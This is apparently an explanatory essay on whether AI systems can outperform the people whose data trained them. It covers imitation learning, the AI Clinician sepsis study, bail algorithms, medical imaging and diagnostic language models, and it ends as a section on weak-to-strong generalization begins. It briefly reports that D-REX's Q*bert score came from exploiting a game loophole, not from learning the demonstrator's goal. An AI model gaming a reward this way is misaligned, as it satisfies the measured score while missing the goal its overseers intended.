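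$$P(\tau_j\text{ is better})=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}.$$

A program then practises in the simulator to maximise this estimated reward. If the reward function has captured the goal, it should give higher scores to play that is better than anything in the demonstrations. The practice makes this different from purely offline learning, and the ranking provides a signal that plain imitation doesn't use.

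T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games when the demonstrators were partly trained programs. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0, and the best demonstration scored 13,235. When the demonstrators were human novices, it beat the best demonstration in three of five games. The human demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. When paid workers instead ranked the programs' demonstrations from videos, they ordered between 63 and 88 percent of pairs correctly, and T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

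D-REX, the later method that creates its own ranking by adding noise to an imitator, beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. Its demonstrators were also partly trained programs. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* gives a condition that guarantees an improvement over the average demonstration:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

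The left side is how much better the best possible policy does than the demonstrations. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the estimated reward for any state. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the right side. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the demonstrators are poor, and hard to obtain when they are nearly optimal.

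Both papers report the best of three training runs, chosen by the true game score, which the learner was not supposed to have. A typical run may have done worse. The most striking result, D-REX's score of 22,544 in Q\*bert against a best demonstration of 850, came from exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. D-REX surpassed the demonstrator under the game's rules, but it probably didn't discover what the demonstrator was trying to do.

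D-REX assumes that more noise makes play steadily worse, which *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) says may not hold in more complex tasks. The paper adds that a reward function learned from demonstrations can mislead the program in situations the demonstrations never covered. Such weaknesses can appear when the demonstrations come from people. In one test in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, non-experts landing a simulated spacecraft with a game controller averaged 173 points, while T-REX, trained on their attempts, scored −569.

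### Better on every measured cost

Another approach avoids guessing a single goal and tries to beat people on every cost at once. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, call a system's behaviour $\xi$ "$\gamma$-superhuman" if

$$P\big(f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi)\ \text{for every cost } k\big)\ge\gamma,$$

where $\tilde\xi$ is a randomly chosen human demonstration and $f_k$ measures cost $k$. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with discounting.) A system that is 78 percent superhuman does at least as well as 78 percent of the demonstrations on all the costs together. Each of the other 22 percent was better on at least one cost, though not necessarily better overall.

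To test the definition, twenty people each made 300 attempts to move a computer cursor to a target. The six costs were the summed squares of the cursor's position, speed and acceleration, measured along the direct line to the target and across it. The new method was 78 percent superhuman on held-out attempts, compared with 50 percent for an older method designed to explain the average demonstration. Removing the slowest demonstrations raised the older method to 72 percent. The new method needed less of this cleaning because it largely ignores demonstrations that are easy to beat.

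The term "superhuman" overstates what this test shows. Ziebart and colleagues note that deleting pauses at the start and end of a recording, or single-step jitters, produces a path that beats the original on the measured costs, so a person's own movement can meet the definition after someone edits the recording. The system also computes its path without a hand or a mouse, and most people would expect a computer to draw a smoother line than a hand does. The result still shows that the method finds efficient paths from uneven examples, which is useful.

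On the harder spacecraft-landing test, one of five versions of the same group's later method beat the average non-expert. It averaged 193 points, against 173 for the held-out human attempts, but fell well short of the best attempt, which scored 303. The other four versions scored between −487 and 6.

### Estimating a policy without running it

A biopsy may later confirm a diagnostic AI's answer, but a treatment policy changes what happens to the patient, and the record shows only the result of what the doctor did. Researchers use off-policy evaluation to try to estimate the new policy's results from those records.

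The standard method is importance weighting. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would. If $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ the doctors' behaviour policy, a patient with $T$ decisions gets the weight

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes. It can be accurate if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes, and if enough patients received the new treatment.

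The number of useful records shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a policy recommends one action at each of ten steps, and clinicians choose that action half the time. A patient's treatment then follows the policy throughout with probability $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 20 of 20,000 records match it. Each of those gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero. If two of the 20 patients died, the estimated death rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 32 percent. If clinicians had followed the policy 80 percent of the time at each step, about 2,150 records would be useful. Off-policy evaluation therefore works best for policies close to current practice, but policies expected to bring a big improvement usually differ more from it.

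### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the best doses. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a system that had learned doses from hospital records. They claimed in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

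The system learned from 80 percent of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. The researchers described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour blocks, for up to 72 hours, and grouped these descriptions into 750 states. Each action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. Survival counted as 100 points and death as −100. As a precaution, the system could recommend only treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often in the patient's current state.

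They built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on the remaining Boston records. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. This separate test was a strength because the version chosen from 500 was probably lucky on the records used to choose it. On the new records, the clinicians' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI's 84.5. Patients whose actual doses were close to the AI's suggestions also had the lowest death rate.

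The press made the claim bolder. *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98 percent of the time, after learning from about 100,000 patients. It actually learned from 13,666 admissions, and most of the others served only to test it. The evaluation estimated average results for whole courses of treatment, so it couldn't show which individual decisions were right.

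The AI's estimated value looks too good when converted into a death rate. Each four-hour block of delay reduced a reward by 1 percent, so survival after all 18 blocks was worth $100\times0.99^{17}\approx84.3$. If $m$ is the death rate, the value is about $84.3(1-2m)$. The clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 16 percent, close to the 16.4 percent that the hospitals recorded. The AI's 84.5 corresponds to no deaths at all. The conversion is rough because some records were shorter, but even without discounting, 84.5 would mean a death rate of about 8 percent, half the recorded one. The researchers themselves wrote that all attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years, so such a large gain from adjusting two familiar treatments would be very surprising. It seems more likely that the estimate depended on a small number of patients, nearly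 all of whom survived.

The weighting makes that plausible. The researchers assumed that the AI would follow its own recommendation 99 percent of the time and choose another action 1 percent of the time, to avoid giving most patients a weight of zero. If that 1 percent is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, a doctor who departs from the AI's advice once still cuts the patient's weight about 2,400-fold, assuming the doctors were equally likely to choose either action. The result also depended on how the researchers grouped patients when estimating the doctors' behaviour. The AI's lower confidence bound was above the clinicians' upper bound in only 66 percent of 500 groupings.

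The low death rate among patients with matching doses is weak evidence too. Doctors gave vasopressors 17 percent of the time and the AI would have given them 30 percent of the time, so both must have chosen no vasopressor at least 53 percent of the time. Their doses matched 58 percent of the time, so in at least nine-tenths of the matches neither chose the drug. Patients who don't need vasopressors are usually less ill and less likely to die, whoever chooses the dose. Omer Gottesman and colleagues had warned about such graphs in 2018, showing that even a random policy can appear to have the lowest death rate where doctors' doses match its own.

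They also described a sepsis policy that recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an approach that doctors had hardly ever tried. Under a short set of guidelines that followed in 2019, readers should ask whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many records actually supported the estimate, and whether the system would behave as intended with new patients. Komorowski and two of his colleagues on the AI Clinician were among the guidelines' authors.

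The first of those questions raises the same problem as the key in the maze. A doctor may give a high dose because a patient looks grey and confused. If the records omit this, the patient is grouped with healthier ones, and the high dose appears to cause deaths that the illness caused. Adding more records with the same omission doesn't correct the mistake. The AI Clinician also had information the doctors lacked, because it received some laboratory results earlier than they would have.

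Jeter et al. (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, questioned the claim by examining the treatments the system suggested for individual patients. This check is useful because a good average can hide recommendations that make no medical sense. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied with more details of their method and new figures. Neither side could settle the main question, because old records don't show what would have happened under other doses. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still wrote of a "severe evaluation challenge" for learned sepsis policies.

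*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the system, defined four hazards in sepsis treatment. In past records, the AI recommended fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians had made in three of the four situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. That is reassuring about some plainly bad doses, but it isn't evidence of better survival. In another later study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients in written scenarios, and seeing the AI's suggestion significantly changed the doses they chose. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the advice, which matters a great deal if doctors follow it.

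*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut mortality from around 13 percent to around 5 percent. A trial that randomly gave some doctors the AI's advice could test this estimate directly. The review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, calls most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids retrospective and hypothesis-generating. The 2018 paper called for prospective trials, and its records justified running one, but they did not show that the AI was better than the doctors.

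### When a decision hides its own outcome

Bail is simpler because the judge makes only one decision, whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail until trial, so the number of useful records doesn't shrink as it does over a series of decisions. But a jailed defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether they would have if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases get a label.

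Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed. Its developers could estimate the risk by looking at released defendants with the same age, charge and record. But the judge may have jailed this person because of something not in the file, such as a threat made in court. The comparison would then make the algorithm's choice look safer than it was.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied this problem with New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome was failure to appear. The algorithm learned from what released defendants had done, not from the judges' opinions. To compare it with the judges, the researchers relied on the fact that some judges release more people than others even though the courts assign cases more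 or less at random.

Imagine that a lenient and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants.

| Decision-maker | Released | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 80 | 11 |

For the last row, the algorithm starts with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and jails the ten it considers riskiest. Seven of those ten had failed to appear, which leaves 11 failures among 80 people. The strict judge released the same number and had 14 failures. The comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done, because the lenient judge released all 80.

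This comparison requires the two groups of defendants to be alike, which random assignment makes likely. It also assumes that the lenient judge is about as good as the strict one at using information that the file omits. It tests the algorithm only on choosing additional defendants to jail, so it can't show whether the algorithm could safely release someone whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

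Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm chose the additional defendants to jail better than the stricter judges did. Some of the judges' mistakes were visible without any adjustment. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. The researchers also built a model of the judges' decisions. It outperformed the judges, much as Goldberg's equations had outperformed the psychologists, so part of the problem was that the judges were inconsistent.

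Their best-known figures are less certain because they come from a simulation. In it, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the jail population by up to 41.9 percent with no more failures. The algorithm could release people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar people whom judges had released. They tested how far hidden differences between the two groups could change the result and still found gains. Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities. In further simulations, the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing as well, so other aims are a less likely explanation for its advantage.

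## When is a medical AI better than the doctors who taught it?

A diagnosis is easier to check than a treatment policy because whether the patient has the disease doesn't depend on what the doctor or the AI decides. To show that the AI was right where doctors were wrong, researchers can use a biopsy, the later course of the illness or the patient's own report, but not labels from more doctors of the same kind.

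| Reference standard | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from doctors like the AI's teachers | Whether the AI agrees with them | Mistakes that these doctors share |
| A panel of specialists | Whether the AI avoids ordinary doctors' slips | Mistakes that specialists share |
| Biopsy or later follow-up | Whether the disease was there | Disease in people who had no biopsy and too little follow-up |
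| Patients' outcomes in a randomised trial | Whether using the AI helps patients | Whether the AI alone is better than a doctor |

The medical systems with the best evidence of outperforming doctors mostly learned from something better than doctors' opinions. Their results show that doctors miss things, which is different from showing that a system can surpass the doctors who labeled its training data.

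### Agreeing with radiologists

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a neural network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". It learned from nearly 100,000 X-rays, with labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' written reports, so those radiologists were its teachers. For the test, four other radiologists at Stanford labelled 420 X-rays.

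The researchers compared labels using the F1 score. If two readers both see pneumonia on $a$ images, and only one of them sees it on another $b$ images, then

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+b}.$$

"CheXNet: Radiologist-Level Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays with Deep Learning" scored the model against each of four radiologists in turn, and its F1 scores averaged 0.435. The paper also scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. One of the four scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet.

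Nothing in this procedure establishes who had pneumonia. It measures agreement, and the published scores are enough to work out how well the radiologists agreed with one another. The formula gives the same result whichever reader counts as the truth, so the radiologists' 16 comparisons include CheXNet's four once and the six pairs of radiologists twice. The average for those pairs is

$$\frac{16\times0.387-4\times0.435}{12}\approx0.37.$$

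CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other. Including CheXNet's label in the radiologists' reference raised their average from 0.37 to 0.387, so it didn't put them at a disadvantage.

Like Goldberg's equations, the network may simply have been more consistent than any one person. That could make it more accurate, but it would score just as well on this test for matching the radiologists' typical reading when that reading is wrong.

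The radiologists also had less information than usual, because they saw only a front view and knew nothing about the patient. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses need a side view. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from fever, cough and blood tests, so even a perfect reading of the image wouldn't settle the diagnosis.

Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through samples of the training images soon afterwards and reported that many labels didn't match what he saw. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that similar networks could tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Since some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others, a network can improve its score by recognizing the hospital, without getting better at detecting pneumonia.

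### A panel that argues

Specialists who discuss their disagreements can correct one another's mistakes. In 2018, Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google asked retina specialists to grade photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and discuss each disagreement until they resolved it. They used the panel's grades to test both a network that had learned mostly from grades given without discussion and the majority vote of a group of ophthalmologists.

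| Moderate or worse eye disease | Majority of ophthalmologists | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Affected eyes detected (%) | 83.8 | 97.1 |
| Unaffected eyes cleared (%) | 98.1 | 92.3 |

Among 1,000 eyes, 100 of them affected, the ophthalmologists' vote would miss about 16 cases and raise 17 false alarms, while the network would miss 3 and raise 69. The network is clearly better at finding the disease, which may matter most in a screening programme, because a specialist can examine the false alarms and a missed case can end in blindness. But the ophthalmologists' vote would be correct for more eyes overall, about 97 percent compared with the network's 93 percent.

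This comes closer than CheXNet to showing that a system outdid the kind of doctor it learned from. But the network was tuned partly with a small set of the panel's grades, so specialists were among its teachers too. The panel also saw only the same photographs, so it could not catch a mistake that the photographs would lead any specialist to make.

### Biopsies and waiting

A biopsy shows whether a lump is cancer, but doctors take biopsies only from patients they already suspect have cancer. This can bias a comparison with an AI in the doctors' favour.

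Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have a cancer that their mammogram could reveal. The radiologist flags 70 of them and an AI flags 75, including 55 that the radiologist also flagged. Only women flagged by the radiologist have a biopsy. The other 30 cancers are found when they cause symptoms or at a later screening. After a year, 12 of the 30 have been found, including 8 that the AI had flagged. The records now contain 82 cancers, of which the radiologist caught 85 percent and the AI 77 percent. Once all 30 have been found, the AI leads by 75 percent to 70 percent.

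Longer follow-up fixes this problem but creates another. Some of the cancers it finds will have started growing after the mammogram, and readers will be wrongly counted as having missed them.

Scott McKinney and colleagues, many of them at Google, took this approach in a 2020 paper in Nature. They counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram in Britain or 27 months in the United States. Each period is the usual gap between screenings plus three months. They compared their AI's decisions with those radiologists had made at the time for 25,856 British women and 3,097 American women.

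| AI compared with | Cancers detected (percentage points) | Healthy women cleared (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First British reader | +2.7 (−3.0 to 8.5) | +1.2 (0.3 to 2.1) |
| American radiologist | +9.4 (4.5 to 13.9) | +5.7 (2.6 to 8.6) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. In Britain, the AI gave fewer false alarms than the first reader, but its lead in finding cancers could have been due to chance. British screening uses two readers, and the results show only that the AI was not much worse than the second. The AI's advantage in the American data is much clearer, but those women came from a single medical centre, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

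In a separate test, six American radiologists read 500 of the mammograms. Given mammograms from one woman with cancer and one without, the AI would rank the cancer case as more suspicious 74 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the average radiologist. A laboratory test like this doesn't fully capture how radiologists work in a clinic, where a missed cancer has consequences.

Later that year, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected that the paper had left out the code and many training details, so nobody else could repeat the work. McKinney's team published more details in response. Outsiders could not check the result for errors in the way that researchers later checked AlphaStar's speed or KataGo's defences, though the objection doesn't show that the result was wrong.

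The AI had also learned from biopsy results, which are better training labels than a radiologist's opinion. Radiologists had influenced these labels only by choosing whom to send for a biopsy. If the AI really is better than a single American radiologist, the labels are probably a large part of the reason.

### Asking the patient

For some conditions, a biopsy can't provide the reference standard. Only the patient knows how much a knee hurts, for example. Radiologists grade arthritis on knee X-rays using a scale that researchers developed in white British populations in the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade, and doctors have often looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

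In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays, without using radiologists' grades as labels. They tested it on about 1,300 patients whose X-rays it had not seen. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9 percent of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's score accounted for 43 percent. Across all patients, the grade explained about 10 percent of the variation in pain, and the network's score explained 16 percent.

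This network apparently found signs of painful damage that the grading scale doesn't record. A network trained to reproduce the grades would have learned to ignore those signs. Pierson and colleagues also found that having a varied group of patients in the training data mattered. The stakes are high because doctors use the grades to help decide who gets a new knee.

Part of the result may have another explanation. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can often identify a patient's race from an X-ray, although radiologists can't. A network that did so could predict more pain for Black patients because they report more on average, and would then seem to explain the difference without detecting anything wrong with the knee. Researchers can exclude this by testing whether the network's scores track pain among patients of the same race.

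The claim is also limited to pain, and the network still left 84 percent of the variation in pain unexplained. It predicts pain better than a grade does, but a trial would have to test whether it also chooses the right patients for surgery.

### A trial of radiologists with AI

The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

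*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported results from the next two years. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round. These include tumours the readers overlooked, so a screening method that misses more tumours will generally have more interval cancers.

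| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Women without cancer cleared (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

HealthDay's headline, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), describes the main result correctly. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, but with 82 cases against 93, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, which narrowly excludes a 20 percent increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by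 saying that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

The difference in cancers found at screening is much less likely to be due to chance, but it may not all be a benefit. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 in total and the other group 355. Some of the extra 65 would probably have appeared after the two years, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. If all 65 were harmless, AI-supported screening found 273 of the other 355, or 77 percent, and most of its lead in sensitivity disappears. Longer follow-up should help to tell these cases apart, because the standard group's total will catch up if the extra cancers were only found earlier.

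MASAI gives good evidence that a screening programme can use this AI to save radiologists a great deal of time without making outcomes worse for patients. An earlier report found that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. MASAI doesn't show whether the AI is better than a radiologist, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. That comparison would have required a third group in which the AI decided alone.

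An accurate AI also doesn't always make the doctors who use it more accurate. In an experiment on six written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, doctors without it scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. Testing an AI alone and testing doctors who use it can therefore produce quite different results, so one test can't replace the other.

### MAI-DxO and the missing textbooks

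The doctors in those six cases were also the baseline for language models, which have produced the boldest recent claims. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, June 2025) introduced Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and reported that it correctly diagnosed 80 percent of very hard cases, compared with 20 percent for doctors.

The 304 cases came from reports in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI could then ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. A language model answered from the full report and made up plausible results for any test the report didn't mention. Another model judged whether the final diagnosis matched the published one closely enough to lead to the same treatment.

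Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain took part, with a median of 12 years' experience. They were not allowed to look anything up, which was reasonable because the answers are online. But the rule meant that the study compared doctors working from memory with a system trained on much of the medical literature.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a revised study, which appeared in Science in October 2026. According to the figures in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors who could use textbooks and online references did far better than those who couldn't.

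| Test | Doctors (%) | MAI-DxO (%) | MAI-DxO's score divided by the doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, no references (2025) | 20 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Hard cases, no references (2026) | 22 | 83 | 3.8 |
| Hard cases, with references (2026) | 36 | 83 | 2.3 |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 47 | 80 | 1.7 |

The AI's lead shrank as the comparison became more like ordinary practice, but at 33 points it was still very large. The 2025 claim of "four times" was true of the test, but much of that advantage came from not letting the doctors use their books.

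All 21 doctors in the first study were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, but the cases covered most of medicine. A family doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would normally send the patient to an oncologist, which the test didn't allow. A mixed test like this favours breadth, as with the chatbot tested on cryptography, law and Dostoevsky. Nori and colleagues raise this themselves, asking whether the AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

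Their data could already give part of the answer. The doctors made 764 diagnoses of 56 cases, so about 14 doctors diagnosed each case. The AI's accuracy could be compared with how often the doctors' most common diagnosis was right, as a simple pooled answer, and with how often at least one doctor was right, as the best doctor's result on each case. The most accurate doctor scored 41 percent overall.

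These doctors were also probably not the AI's teachers in any useful sense. The underlying model, OpenAI's o3, learned medicine from text, much of it written by specialists. The case reports offer a closer comparison. In this series, an invited expert normally works through the case before the article reveals the answer, so the journal has a record of the specialist's conclusion. The AI would need to see the full write-up from the start, as the expert does.

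Most of the accuracy came from o3, not from MAI-DxO, the system Microsoft built around it. o3 alone solved 78.6 percent of the cases, and one version of MAI-DxO solved 79.9 percent. That version mainly saved money, ordering about $2,400 of tests per case compared with $7,850 for o3 alone. The automated judge was also o3, which could have favoured answers like its own. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of its verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which were too strict, so this probably didn't inflate the result much.

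More importantly, Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose 10 in 10,000 ordinary patients have a certain rare disease. An AI that flags 8 of them but also flags 5 percent of the others will raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of the patients it flags will have the disease. A system tuned on cases where the diagnosis is nearly always serious could easily behave like this, and the test would not reveal it.

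The gatekeeper also answered in clear clinical language. Real patients forget things, mention the important symptom last or don't speak the doctor's language, and somebody has to examine them. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) included the two main qualifications, that the cases were simulated and that the doctors weren't specialists working together. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients instead of cases already diagnosed in a medical journal. In a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its conclusions with those of doctors.

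### A word that disappeared

In December 2024, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues posted a preprint called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. By June 2025, its abstract stated that OpenAI's o1 models had shown "superhuman diagnostic and reasoning abilities" in every experiment. *Science* published the work in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The published version dropped "superhuman" from both the title and the abstract, and its abstract states that the model "outperformed physician baselines".

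The results had hardly changed. The most realistic experiment used records of real emergency patients, 79 in the preprint and 76 in the published version. The model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, using only the written record. Two other doctors rated the lists without being told who had written them. These are the published percentages of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

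| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

When patients arrived, the model was right about 51 of them and the better doctor about 42. By the time they were admitted, the model was right about two more patients than that doctor, while the two doctors differed by seven. The human baseline was only two doctors, so another doctor might have matched or beaten the model at that stage.

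The blinding worked fairly well but perhaps not perfectly. One rater hardly ever guessed. The other answered "can't tell" 83.6 percent of the time and correctly named the source 15.2 percent of the time. If both figures are shares of all the lists, more than nine out of ten of this rater's guesses were right, so some lists must have been recognisable.

Some of the other experiments did not support the word "superhuman". On the six written cases mentioned above, the model scored a median of 97 percent, and doctors with ordinary resources scored 74 percent. The estimated difference of 20 points had a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so it fell just short of statistical significance. The model also did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The preprint reported both results but still described "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment".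 The published version lists them among its limitations, as cases where o1 did not clearly improve on earlier models.

The biggest gap came from five cases about managing patients, where the model scored a median of 89 percent, compared with 34 percent for doctors with ordinary resources. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the paper, allenlimd argues that this gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better. The scoring is a likely problem, because graders awarded points for each item on a list, and a model that writes at length will mention more of them than a busy doctor who writes down only what they would do. Penalising unnecessary steps, or limiting everyone to the same number of words, would test whether the scoring explains the gap.

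Independent experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* mostly praised the study but narrowed its claim. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to a press release that described the model as outdoing doctors in emergency room decisions, because the model had only given second opinions on written records. Wei Xing pointed out that the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model gets wrong. A system could do better than doctors on average and still do worse for some groups, such as elderly patients or people with unusual symptoms.

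"Superhuman" was the wrong word for a comparison with two doctors on 76 patients, and the new title is more accurate. But a language model from 2024 still gave better second opinions from written emergency records than the two experienced doctors did, and current models are considerably stronger.

### What happens when reviewers count the studies

Systematic reviews show that these problems are common. In 2019, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues found 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals on medical images. Only 14 tested both on the same images and reported enough data to combine. In those 14, the AI detected 87.0 percent of disease cases and correctly cleared 92.5 percent of patients without the disease, compared with 86.4 and 90.5 percent for the professionals. The two performed about equally, and the reviewers warned that even this result might overstate the AI's performance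 because so few studies had tested it on patients from somewhere new.

In 2020, Myura Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with clinicians. In 61 of them, the abstract described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Only nine had collected their data prospectively, and six had tested the AI in a real clinical setting. The median study compared the AI with four experts, the same number as CheXNet. The reviewers judged 58 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only 31 of the 81 stated that further prospective studies were needed.

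Karoline Freeman and colleagues found in 2021 that whether AI outperformed radiologists at breast screening depended heavily on how the study was designed. In all five small studies that tested radiologists in a laboratory, the AI beat the average radiologist. Three large studies, with about 80,000 women, compared 36 AI systems with the decisions radiologists had made in practice. Thirty-four of the systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

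The large studies are probably more accurate, but they have the bias described earlier. The original radiologist's decision determined who had a biopsy, so some cancers that only the AI spotted would have counted as false alarms. The systems they tested are also old now. MASAI's results are better evidence about current screening, although they are for radiologists working with AI.

In 2025, Hirotaka Takita and colleagues combined 83 studies of diagnosis by language models. The models were right 52 percent of the time on average, about as often as non-specialist doctors but 16 percentage points less often than specialists. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the average is a poor guide to what the best models can do today. The gap between the two groups of doctors is still useful, because it shows how much the result can depend on which doctors the models are compared with. The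 reviewers rated 76 percent of the studies as being at high risk of bias, often because the test sets were small or because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

Suhana Bedi and colleagues had earlier reviewed 519 studies of language models in health care and found that only 5 percent used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions and invented cases, in which someone has already decided which facts matter and what the answer is.

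## What does weak-to-strong generalization show about surpassing a teacher?

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. This happens often with language models, mainly because the strong model has already learned a good deal about the task before it trains on those labels. But researchers can confirm that it is more accurate only because they have the true labels. If the teachers were people and the task was too hard for people to judge, nobody would have the true labels.

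### Three models and a score

The method comes from a team at OpenAI that wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the people. Their experiment has three steps:

1. They train a small model on true labels for a task. This model is the weak teacher, and it then labels a fresh set of examples.
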